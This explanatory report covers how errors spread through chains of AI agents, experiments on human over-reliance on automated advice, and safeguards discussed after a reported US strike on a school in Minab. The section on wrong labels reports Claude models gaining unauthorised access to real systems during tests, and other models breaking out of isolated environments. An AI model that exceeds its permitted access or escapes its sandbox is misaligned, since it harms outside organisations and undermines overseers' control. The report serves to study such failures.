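Access to the problem raised the main model's accuracy by 39.2 points with the fault, but also by 30.0 points without it, and the difference could be due to chance. Much of the gain therefore came from restoring information that the chain lost even without the fault. A three-stage version of the chain gives clearer evidence of recovery from errors, because the same model gained 43.3 points with a fault and nothing without one.

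Most of the benefit came from giving the problem to the stage immediately after the error. This alone raised the main model's accuracy with the fault from 20.8% to 53.3%, and it added about 60 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) to a chain that used roughly 918 per problem. Giving the problem to the next stage as well raised accuracy to 60.0%, and giving it to the last stage added nothing further.

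### Blanked words, full history and a blind inspector

The stages that received the problem also had longer prompts, and the extra length alone might have helped. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced words in the problem with blanks, keeping the number of word positions the same. With every word blank, the main model's accuracy was 22.1% of the chain's accuracy with the full problem and no fault. This share rose as more words became visible, reaching 69.2% when all of them were. Accuracy also rose on the other three models, so the improvement came from the problem's content, not the prompt's length.

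Widely used agent frameworks often pass on more than the previous message, so the strict version of this chain is harsher than normal practice. But if the first message is wrong, a full history still contains the error. When later stages could already read the problem, adding all the earlier outputs made no measurable difference on three models and lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.5 points. Giving the problem to stages that already had the full history still raised accuracy on all four models. Some frameworks include the original task in the history, which gives later stages both the problem and the earlier outputs.

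Bu and colleagues also tested an inspector, an agent that reviews the work of the others. Accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher with an inspector that could read the problem than with one that could not. An inspector without the problem can make only a shared-source check. On the two Qwen models, this inspector did not change the result on any problem. On Phi-4 and Llama, it introduced new errors when there was no planted error to find, lowering accuracy by 19.2 and 13.3 points respectively.

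Showing later stages the original problem did not always stop a wrong message from misleading the model. When every later stage could see the problem, replacing the faulty message with meaningless text of the same length raised Phi-4's accuracy by 24.2 points, so the message was still misleading Phi-4 even with the correct information beside it. The same replacement lowered the main model's accuracy by 19.2 points, perhaps because the rest of the faulty message was useful.

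### Comparison with a single model call

Bu and colleagues also had each model answer the problem directly in a single call. With no planted error, the single call beat the strict four-stage chain by 26.7 points on Qwen3-14B, 12.5 on Qwen3-8B and 31.7 on Llama. On Phi-4 the chain scored 5.8 points higher, which could be chance. The three-stage chain performed about as well as a single call.

It may therefore be safest not to use a chain for a problem that fits in one prompt. A company might still need a chain because different steps use different tools, or because only some agents are allowed to read customer records.

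The four models were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and Bu and colleagues had switched off their reasoning modes. The experiment also planted only one kind of error, at one place in the chain. The same error did little damage on tasks with two possible answers. A current model would make fewer mistakes of its own and might notice a false step more often. But even a perfect model can't recover a number that the first stage left out if no later stage can read the original problem.

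### How many errors chains inherit in ordinary use

Both experiments planted an error in every faulty run, so they measured the effects of errors but not their frequency. If the arithmetic fault affected only one problem in ten, the main model's accuracy in the strict chain would fall from 56.7% to about 53.1%, and the chain's own errors would cause far more wrong answers than the planted one.

Studies of naturally occurring errors show a similar pattern. *Show Me the Answer* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds items on dashboards, which are screens of charts. To find the highest bar in the lower-right chart, for example, it first selects the chart and then looks for the bar. The first stage selected the wrong area in 38 of 414 tests, but the system still found the right item in 14 of those 38 (36.8%).

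In 12 of these 14 rescues, the second stage did not have to correct anything, because the selected area still contained the item. The area counted as wrong because it overlapped too little with the correct chart. Of the system's 174 wrong answers, 150 came after the first stage had selected the correct chart. In 135 of these, the second stage also failed when the researchers gave it the exact chart. The system relies heavily on specialised vision programs, so it is only loosely comparable to a chain of language-model agents.

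New errors also outnumbered inherited ones in *CoCoReviewBench*, the benchmark for AI reviewers of scientific papers. In a second path through the chain that produced its data, entries with faulty input accounted for only 3.17% of the late errors. The late errors were concentrated in certain papers. In a sample of 50 papers, 48% had no late errors and 18% had only late errors. Difficult papers probably cause mistakes at several stages, which can make errors look inherited even when none passed from one stage to the next.

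These results don't contradict the planted-error experiments, because inherited errors can be both rare and damaging. How much a team should spend on stopping them depends on how often its first stage is wrong and how much harm one wrong result can do.

### The reported 17-fold amplification

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gives a much larger estimate. It compares single agents with teams in 260 configurations on six benchmarks, and all the systems had the same total amount of reasoning text. On its measure of error amplification, where a single agent scores 1.0, agents working independently scored 17.2, decentralised teams 7.8, a hybrid design 5.1 and teams with a central coordinator 4.4.

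The 17.2 figure probably describes errors made during the work, since the measure's name refers to traces, the records of the agents' steps. It can't generally mean that teams gave 17.2 times as many wrong final answers as a single agent. If a single agent failed on 10% of tasks, a team would have to fail on 172%. The paper's statistical analysis found no clear link between the measure and how well a system performed.

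*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the figures 17.2 and 4.4 alongside a theorem about final failures. The theorem defines amplification as the whole team's failure probability divided by a single agent's. If n agents work unchecked on separate parts of a task and make errors independently, this ratio can't exceed n. A ratio of 17.2 would then need at least 18 agents, but the scaling study found that each agent's share of the reasoning budget became too small beyond three or four. The two papers therefore probably measure different things.

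The scaling figures also come mostly from agents working in parallel, so they don't show how far a wrong input spreads along a chain. They do suggest that teams make fewer errors when a coordinator can see every agent's work.

### When the label on the whole setting is wrong

The planted errors changed single figures or steps, but a wrong label can misdescribe everything an agent encounters. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company reported a fourth incident in September. The Claude models were far stronger than those in the experiments.

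In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic explained that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. The models treated real systems as simulated, the reverse of the 1979 NORAD error, in which operators saw a simulated attack on a display meant for real ones.

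A checker that accepted the label "simulation" could have approved every step, because breaking into a server can be the assigned task in a simulation, even though it is an attack on a real system. To find the error, someone had to test whether the label was true, for example by trying to reach an outside website before the test began.

The models also came across evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended, but found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

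If nearly all such tests really are isolated, a model could reasonably have treated the label as probably right. But pausing a test, like slowing a train after an earthquake alert, does little harm compared with the harm it may prevent. Stopping could therefore be justified even if the label was probably right.

A wrong label does not explain every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions there. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The label "isolated" was apparently correct until the models broke out.

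According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's search for such incidents also missed one, the fourth. The company had used AI agents to search 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents. It also signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation with access to transcripts and staff.

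## Experiments on people who check automated advice under time pressure

Organisations often put a person near the end of a decision chain to catch wrong outputs before anyone acts on them. Without the original problem to check against, a human reviewer can miss errors, just as an AI inspector can. But people also miss errors when the evidence that would expose them is on the screen. Researchers have measured how often this happens and whether time pressure makes it more common. Time pressure usually makes people follow automated advice more, but the evidence that it makes them accept more wrong advice is mixed.

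### Errors of commission and errors of omission

Automation bias takes two forms. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system raised no alert. Suppose airport software marks a harmless umbrella as a weapon. A screener who detains the passenger without looking at the X-ray makes an error of commission. If the software marks nothing and the screener therefore overlooks a clearly visible knife, that is an error of omission.

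*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference presentation on nuclear regulation, describes how reviewers can treat the lack of a warning as evidence of safety when the system cannot detect the problem. Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence may have made this error. It is harder to study than errors of commission (acting on wrong advice), because most experiments give people advice and count how often they follow it.

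Errors of commission can be common even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

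### West Point cadets and the general public

The most direct evidence on soldiers comes from an aircraft identification task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) first gave it to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants learned to distinguish friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft in partly hidden pictures.

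In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in training.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice in about 20% of rounds. The share peaked at 25% among people with a modest background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The 16% is less certain than the other figures because few participants had that much background. All three figures include changes for the better and for the worse.

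In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains Army officers, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

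| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of rounds in which the AI advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after correct AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

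The cadets were therefore less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. That description made almost no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between friend and enemy, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

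*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller gap in the same direction between tutors and online crowd workers. When an AI label was wrong, tutors were also wrong in 66.0% of cases and crowd workers in 75.5%. Relevant experience seems to help in both settings, but experienced people still miss many errors.

In the aircraft task, participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had the shorter time limit, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last. Any of these differences could explain the increase, so the task can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

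### Experiments that vary the time allowed

*Offloading Score* (2026), which introduces a measure of how much people rely on AI, says there is "robust" evidence that time pressure increases reliance. To test the measure, the researchers gave programmers either one hour or four to build a web application and expected higher scores in the shorter sessions. But people can rely more on advice without accepting more errors, especially if most of the advice is right, and experiments that separate these two effects have less consistent results.

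In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, after a two-week break, saw the estimates of a real AI system. Half the images came with a 10-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold for genetic testing.

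Wrong AI advice overturned a correct answer in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. With so few cases, a rise of three percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value, compared with 19.4 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate:

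reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

A score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its estimate. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. For an expert whose own estimate was 20% when the AI's was 40%, the increase would move the final answer from 29.6% to 30.8%. The effect is statistically significant but small. The AI improved accuracy overall, and under the countdown it reduced the experts' average error from 15.3 to 12.2 points.

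*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants decided whether both pictures showed the same person, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. They changed their decision in 17.7% of the 2-second trials and 14.8% of the 10-second trials.

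When the system was wrong, its answer reduced the participants' accuracy by 44% in the 2-second trials and by 31% in the 10-second trials. The difference between the time limits was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each limit, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. An earlier version with easier faces showed a similar pattern, also without significant effects.

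*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect. Its 316 participants prescribed drugs to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules. An AI recommended the best drug in 60% of cases, a second-best drug in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw timers, including one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds per patient.

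People who saw the advice before answering followed wrong or second-best advice 59% of the time with a timer and 41% of the time without one. For people who had to answer before seeing the advice, the figures were 44% and 36%. The AI still helped people under time pressure. Timers lowered average scores from 66% to 51% among people without AI, but only from 77% to 74% among people who saw the advice first.

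| Experiment | Time allowed | Measure of wrong advice accepted | More time | Less time | Clear increase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | No countdown or 10 seconds | Correct answers overturned, share of all estimates | 7% | 7% | No |
| Hua and colleagues | 10 or 2 seconds | Loss of accuracy when the system was wrong | 31% | 44% | No |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | No timer or 60 seconds | Agreement with wrong or second-best advice | 41% | 59% | Yes |
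| Swaroop and colleagues, own answer first | No timer or 60 seconds | Agreement with wrong or second-best advice | 36% | 44% | Marginal |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable, because each experiment counted errors differently. For example, Swaroop and colleagues also counted people who would have given the same wrong answer without the AI.

The results may differ because people in a hurry tend to choose whichever answer takes the least effort. When the advice comes first, copying it is quicker than working through the rules, but people who have already answered save time by keeping their answer. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cao and others that fits this explanation. People who had less time to reconsider after seeing AI advice usually relied on it less.

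In Hua and colleagues' study, participants also answered before seeing the system's answer, but they still relied on the system more when they had less time to look at the faces. They could take as long as they liked to respond, so the time limit affected only how well they saw the faces. When the system was wrong, participants changed 33% of the answers they had called guesses but only 6.7% of those they had called definite. A shorter look could therefore increase reliance by making people less sure of their own answers.

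In a simulation of missile-strike planning, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that planners used the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

### Rejecting correct advice

People also sometimes reject correct advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. The Vincennes crew made a comparable mistake when they disregarded the ship's correct altitude data.

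Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but their figures probably exaggerate how common aversion was. The cadets had AI advice in 516 easier rounds, and it was correct in about half of them. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rounds as rejections of correct advice, which would mean the cadets rejected it almost nine times in ten. That is hard to believe, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right. The count probably includes many rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

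The face-matching experiment gives clearer evidence. With the system's help, participants were right 78.9% of the time, but they could have reached 92.3% by always following its advice. The published counts imply that participants accepted correct advice only about half the time when it contradicted their first answer.

Time pressure can lead people to make better use of a reliable aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises earlier research in which operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure they complied more and did as well as the aid or better. But in two luggage-screening experiments described in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, time pressure did not improve overall performance, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

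Time pressure also makes people miss things for reasons unrelated to advice. In another luggage experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high time pressure, mostly because screeners overlooked more forbidden items.

Someone who copied every answer from the face-matching system would have scored higher than nearly all the participants, but would also have let through every one of the system's errors. If a reviewer's job is to stop rare wrong inputs, the share of errors the reviewer misses matters more than the average score, and following the system more often raises that share.

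### Twenty reviewers and 1,000 cases

Suppose 20 reviewers have to check 1,000 cases between them. If they all work for 24 hours without sleeping, they have an average of 28.8 minutes per case. If each works one eight-hour shift, they have 9.6 minutes. If only two hours remain, they have 2.4 minutes.

The times in this table are invented, but they show which checks fit.

| Check | Minutes | Fits in 28.8 minutes with all the others | Fits in 2.4 minutes |
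|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the record and the recommendation | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Look at the picture already in the file | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Search public sources for the name and address | 5 | Yes | No |
| Find a newer picture and compare it | 8 | Yes | No |
| Phone someone who knows the place or person | 10 | Yes | No |

All five checks take 25 minutes. When the time falls by a factor of twelve, to 2.4 minutes, a reviewer can do only the two that rely on material already in the file, and the search for new evidence stops altogether. The 20 seconds per name that an Israeli officer reported in Gaza would be too short even to reread the record.

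The team could instead use its two hours to review 96 cases fully and leave 904 unchecked. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 cases are wrong, that a full review catches 80% of errors, and that a quick one catches 20%. Quick reviews of every case would catch about ten errors, while full reviews of 96 randomly chosen cases would catch about four.

But if the errors come from outdated records, and the quick review uses the same records, it may catch none. Catching four errors is then the better result, even though most cases get no review. The reviewers therefore need some idea of how the errors arose before they divide up their time.

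### From the laboratory to a crisis

In most of these experiments, everything participants needed was on the screen, at least for a few seconds. A real reviewer may have to request a picture from another office or phone someone who does not answer, so a 60-second limit in the laboratory may be more generous than several minutes at work. Hua and colleagues note that passport officers have reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, but those officers must also handle the document and the traveller.

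Wrong advice is also far more frequent in most experiments than in systems an organisation would choose to use. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who handles 20 a day will see an error about once every 50 working days, and by then checking may seem pointless. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Experiments may therefore understate automation bias with reliable software.

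Stein argues that slow reviews carry this risk too. Nuclear regulators may spend months on an application and have several layers of review, but they can still stop checking AI output after it has been reliable for months.

The time pressure also differs. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases, not because of a countdown. Someone with a queue can spend longer on a strange case and less on the next, which a fixed countdown prevents. However, the pressure from a queue can last for weeks.

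Time pressure may also affect how people work after it ends. In another experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. They did not rely on bad advice significantly more in the timed blocks, apparently because people who had once worked under a timer kept working fast without one. An office that learns to review quickly during an emergency could similarly keep doing so when it has time again.

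*Raising the Stakes* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that people are more careful when lives depend on the answer. Participants facing higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. This was only a trend, and no experiment can ethically reproduce the stakes of a missile warning.

The experiments also leave out the chain of command. Each participant decided alone, and nobody ordered them to approve more cases. Kahn and colleagues caution that even officers who trust AI only as much as its accuracy justifies could make harmful decisions if senior commanders adopt procedures that require them to trust it more. Training analysts to doubt the software would have had limited value before the Minab strike if, as CNN reported, senior commanders bypassed warnings that the target data was old.

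## Measures that stop a wrong input from spreading

Before the Minab strike, senior commanders reportedly bypassed alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform that prompted staff to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting. A safeguard can therefore work as designed and still not stop a wrong input if people bypass it, so each measure below has to be judged partly by whether it still works when people are in a hurry.

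### Source, date and expiry on every label

A label is easier to check if it includes its source, the date of its evidence and an expiry date. Once the label expires, the software treats it as unknown until somebody rechecks it. "Naval facility" would become "naval facility, according to a 2013 satellite image, expired 2015".

The benefit of rechecking records depends on how often the facts change. Suppose that 1% of the military buildings on a list switch to civilian use each year. After ten years without checks, about 96 of 1,000 records would be wrong. If analysts checked every record once a year and caught every change, about five would be wrong at any given time.

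The five checks in the earlier example of 20 reviewers took 25 minutes per case. At that rate, checking 1,000 records would take about 417 hours, or two eight-hour shifts for 26 analysts. A large military could supply that many analysts, but new satellite pictures might be harder to get.

The Iran campaign suggests that a rule requiring data to be updated before use can fail when time is short. 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a Xinhua summary of CNN's reporting, writes that both target databases, MIDB and MARS, carried notices that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use. Short of time, staff first updated information on mobile targets that directly threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority targets, including the girls' school that the US struck, kept old information, some of it ten years old.

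That order made sense as a ranking of threats, but a fixed building is also the easiest target to postpone, because it will still be there after somebody has checked it. An expiry date that blocked the strike would have taken the Minab building off the first day's list with little military disadvantage.

But blocking the 1,000 ten-year-old records until they are checked would also keep commanders from using the about 904 that are still right. Commanders would want a way to override the block, and if one override can cover a whole list, the block becomes just another warning. Requiring a separate override and a written reason for each target would make it harder to bypass the block for a whole list.

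People can also renew a record's expiry date without learning anything new. Reviewers looked at the Minab building several times, so a "last reviewed" date could have made its record seem current. The expiry date should depend on the age of the newest evidence.

The evidence for expiry dates is indirect. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by Pentagon staff and outside researchers, calls for "periodic or event-driven revalidation" of military AI. This refers to the AI systems, not the records they read, but the same idea can be applied to records. For example, a new wall in a satellite picture could trigger a check of a record before its expiry date.

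### Checks at the first handover

A boundary check compares a record with other evidence before a later stage uses it. Such checks removed most of the planted errors in Singh and Pawar's experiment, but the checks relied on reference values, which a targeting office usually lacks.

The nearest equivalent in targeting is the no-strike list of protected sites such as hospitals, schools and mosques. Madhani, Frankel and colleagues (2026) write in *Clarification*, an Associated Press notice, that a Pentagon office was discussing in March how to update outdated no-strike lists. Checking an old target list against an old no-strike list can fail in the same way as the database search before the Belgrade bombing.

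Mapping the civilians near a target can provide newer evidence. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a 2022 Pentagon strategy called for real-time mapping of civilian presence before an attack, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) describes how US forces had also come to rely on several intelligence sources and to confirm that a target was lawful before approving a strike.

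Crootof reports that the Pentagon hired about 166 people for this work. She cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of the civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. They also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This is some evidence against the view that protecting civilians makes a force less effective, but it doesn't prove that the checks helped the missions, because better intelligence could explain both the higher success rate and the lower rate of harm.

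This measure fails when there are too few people to do it. If the ten-person civilian-harm team at Central Command had split 1,000 targets and reviewed them in 24 hours without sleeping, each person would have had about 14 minutes per target. After the cuts, the one remaining person would have had 86 seconds. The team could have done much of the work before the war, when the targets first went on the list.

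### Passing on uncertainty

A stage can also pass on the probability that its output is correct. Suppose a strike is justified only if a building belongs to the military, is still in use and has no civilians inside. If analysts are 90% sure of each point and these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 73%. A commander who sees only three ticks on a form may assume the chance is much higher.

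For stored records, the stated confidence should also fall with age. If a label was 98% likely to be right when an analyst made it, and 1% of such buildings change use each year, the probability after t years is

p(t) = 0.98 × 0.99ᵗ

After ten years it is about 89%. The calculation needs only a date and a rough rate of change, so it takes almost no computation. Estimating the rate takes some work, because somebody has to recheck a random sample of old records.

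People may still ignore or drop the number, just as CNBC's banner left out the anchor's doubt about the tariff headline. And when hundreds of targets are all marked "89%", no one can tell from the figure which one is the school.

A confidence score can also measure the wrong thing. Software that compares a record with three copies of itself may report very high confidence because they all match, even if the record is wrong. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that an AI system may give its operators the answers they want, for example by playing down the expected harm to civilians.

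### Carrying a correction to everyone who used the wrong data

If an error gets past these checks and somebody finds it later, the correction has to reach everyone who relied on the wrong record. Food companies use batch numbers to recall every jar from a bad batch. A similar method works for a database if every target list and strike plan keeps the identifiers of the records it was based on. When an analyst corrects a record, the software finds the lists and plans based on it, suspends them and notifies the people responsible.

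More than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026), so emailing colleagues about a wrong input is not enough. Connecting old databases is expensive, and the years of delay to MARS suggest that it is also slow. The 2019 note about the school is the clearest evidence of what happens when databases are not connected.

Automatic corrections are risky because a wrong correction would spread just as fast as a right one. An enemy could also set up a fake school website to protect a base. Suspending a target when a new report arrives is therefore safer than rewriting the record, and an analyst can then decide which version is right.

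Secrecy can also prevent corrections, because people without access to a plan can't point out its mistakes. Cohen reports that the Pentagon and Central Command increasingly used classification to restrict access to planning details that the military services had previously shared.

Fear of the reaction to bad news may have a similar effect. In June 2025, a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said senior leaders did not want a repeat, and linked this to the missing third stage of the Minab damage review. This is one unnamed person's account of other people's motives, but a recall system depends on people willing to report bad news.

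### Limits on approvals per hour

An approval limit fixes how many cases an office may pass in an hour, based on the time that a proper check takes:

approvals per hour = reviewers × 60 / minutes per check

With 20 reviewers and 25-minute checks, the limit is 48 approvals an hour. An office that wants to approve more has to add reviewers rather than shorten the checks. A thousand targets would take about 21 hours, so even the first day's strikes in Iran would have fitted within this limit. But keeping 20 reviewers on duty around the clock takes 60 people working eight-hour shifts.

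The case for a limit is that software speeds up proposals much more than checking. CSIS calls the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, added that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

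A limit can lead to deaths on the military's own side, because a missile launcher that leaves before anyone approves the strike may fire the next day. An exception for moving targets that pose an immediate threat would reduce this risk, and it would not have applied to a building in Minab. But commanders in a hurry could apply the exception too broadly, and a limit on numbers doesn't ensure careful review, since a reviewer can wait out the 25 minutes and then click "approve".

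Most of the evidence on limits comes from cases without them, such as the 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described. Nobody appears to have tested an hourly limit on strike approvals.

Brian Hudson proposes borrowing another kind of limit, the "error budget", from software engineering. When a service fails more often than its operators have agreed to tolerate, they stop releasing new features until they understand the problem. Hudson wants a similar public rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

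Such a rule could not have saved the children at Minab, but it could have protected people near later targets with equally old records. The military took up to a week to complete the reviews that indicated US responsibility, and by then it had struck thousands more targets. Like a trading halt, a pause helps only if it lasts until somebody has found the error. A military that is in charge of counting its own mistakes also has a reason to find fewer of them.

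### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before it authorises a strike. It also added more open-source intelligence, from public material such as websites and maps, to give analysts a better picture of civilian activity. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, reports these changes and dozens of others that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the Maven software. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian.

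These changes address the right problem, because public sources would have shown the school and a review immediately before a strike is the last chance to catch an outdated record. But no one has published how old a record may be or whether an outdated one blocks a strike. If the new procedure only produces more warnings, senior commanders can bypass those too.

Maven still can't correct outdated entries in the official databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes that target from a plan, the building may stay in the database as a naval facility, and another planner could select it a year later. The analyst's note from 2019 likewise didn't lead to a correction in the database. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence could cause more deadly mistakes.

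### Using AI to check the records

AI is well suited to part of this work. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts think software could compare target records with services such as Google Maps and send the mismatches to a person. It can go through thousands of records overnight without the lapses in attention that people have during repetitive work.

Suppose that ten of 1,000 records are outdated, and that software using current images flags eight of them along with 5% of the correct records. That makes about 58 flagged records. At 25 minutes per record, analysts need about 24 hours to check them, instead of 417 hours for the whole list.

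If the software reads only the database, it compares the label with itself and may catch none of the ten. Something like this may have happened at Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Semafor's sources had described the site as an old entry on a list that people prepared. Both accounts could be true if Maven took its recommendation from that list.

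Maps can also be out of date, as they were before the Belgrade bombing. A building may be too new, small or remote for anyone to have mapped it.

People may also stop checking records that the software doesn't flag. In the example above, suppose that analysts would catch five of the ten outdated records without the software. If they check only what it flags, two get through instead of five. But if the software catches only three, seven get through, and the office would have done better without it. So before an office cuts its reviewers, it needs to know the software's escape rate, which it can measure by planting outdated records among the real ones.

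Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures and make them part of the institution, even when the AI didn't create the faulty intelligence. The Pentagon's choices since 2025 partly support this concern, because it cut its civilian-harm staff and then expanded software checks. No public test shows whether the new functions work.

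### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that scores people's credit or sets priorities for emergency services. Developers must use training and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it.

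These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act's main data-quality duty covers the data that developers use to build and test a system. An outdated record usually enters later, once the system is running. At that stage, the Act requires organisations that control the input data to ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A regulator could read "relevant" to exclude a ten-year-old address, but the Act sets no age limit for data.

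The human-oversight duty has a similar gap. A bank employee may have the training and authority to reject a credit score but have only the record that produced it to check it against. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match. This catches individual mistakes, but the same blurred photograph may mislead both people.

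The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover Lavender or Maven even if a European army used them. It would probably not have covered the spreadsheet involved in England's lost COVID-19 tests either, because a spreadsheet that follows fixed rules is not AI under the Act.

In war, the law of armed conflict applies instead. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that this duty must extend to the accuracy and reliability of any AI used in targeting. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though its military accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The meaning of "feasible" is open to dispute, especially on the first day of a war.

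### US rules on autonomous weapons and military AI

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing after the Iran war began, point out that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend targets. Maven is such a system. A Tomahawk that hits the coordinates a person entered can meet the directive's standard even if the person relied on an outdated record.

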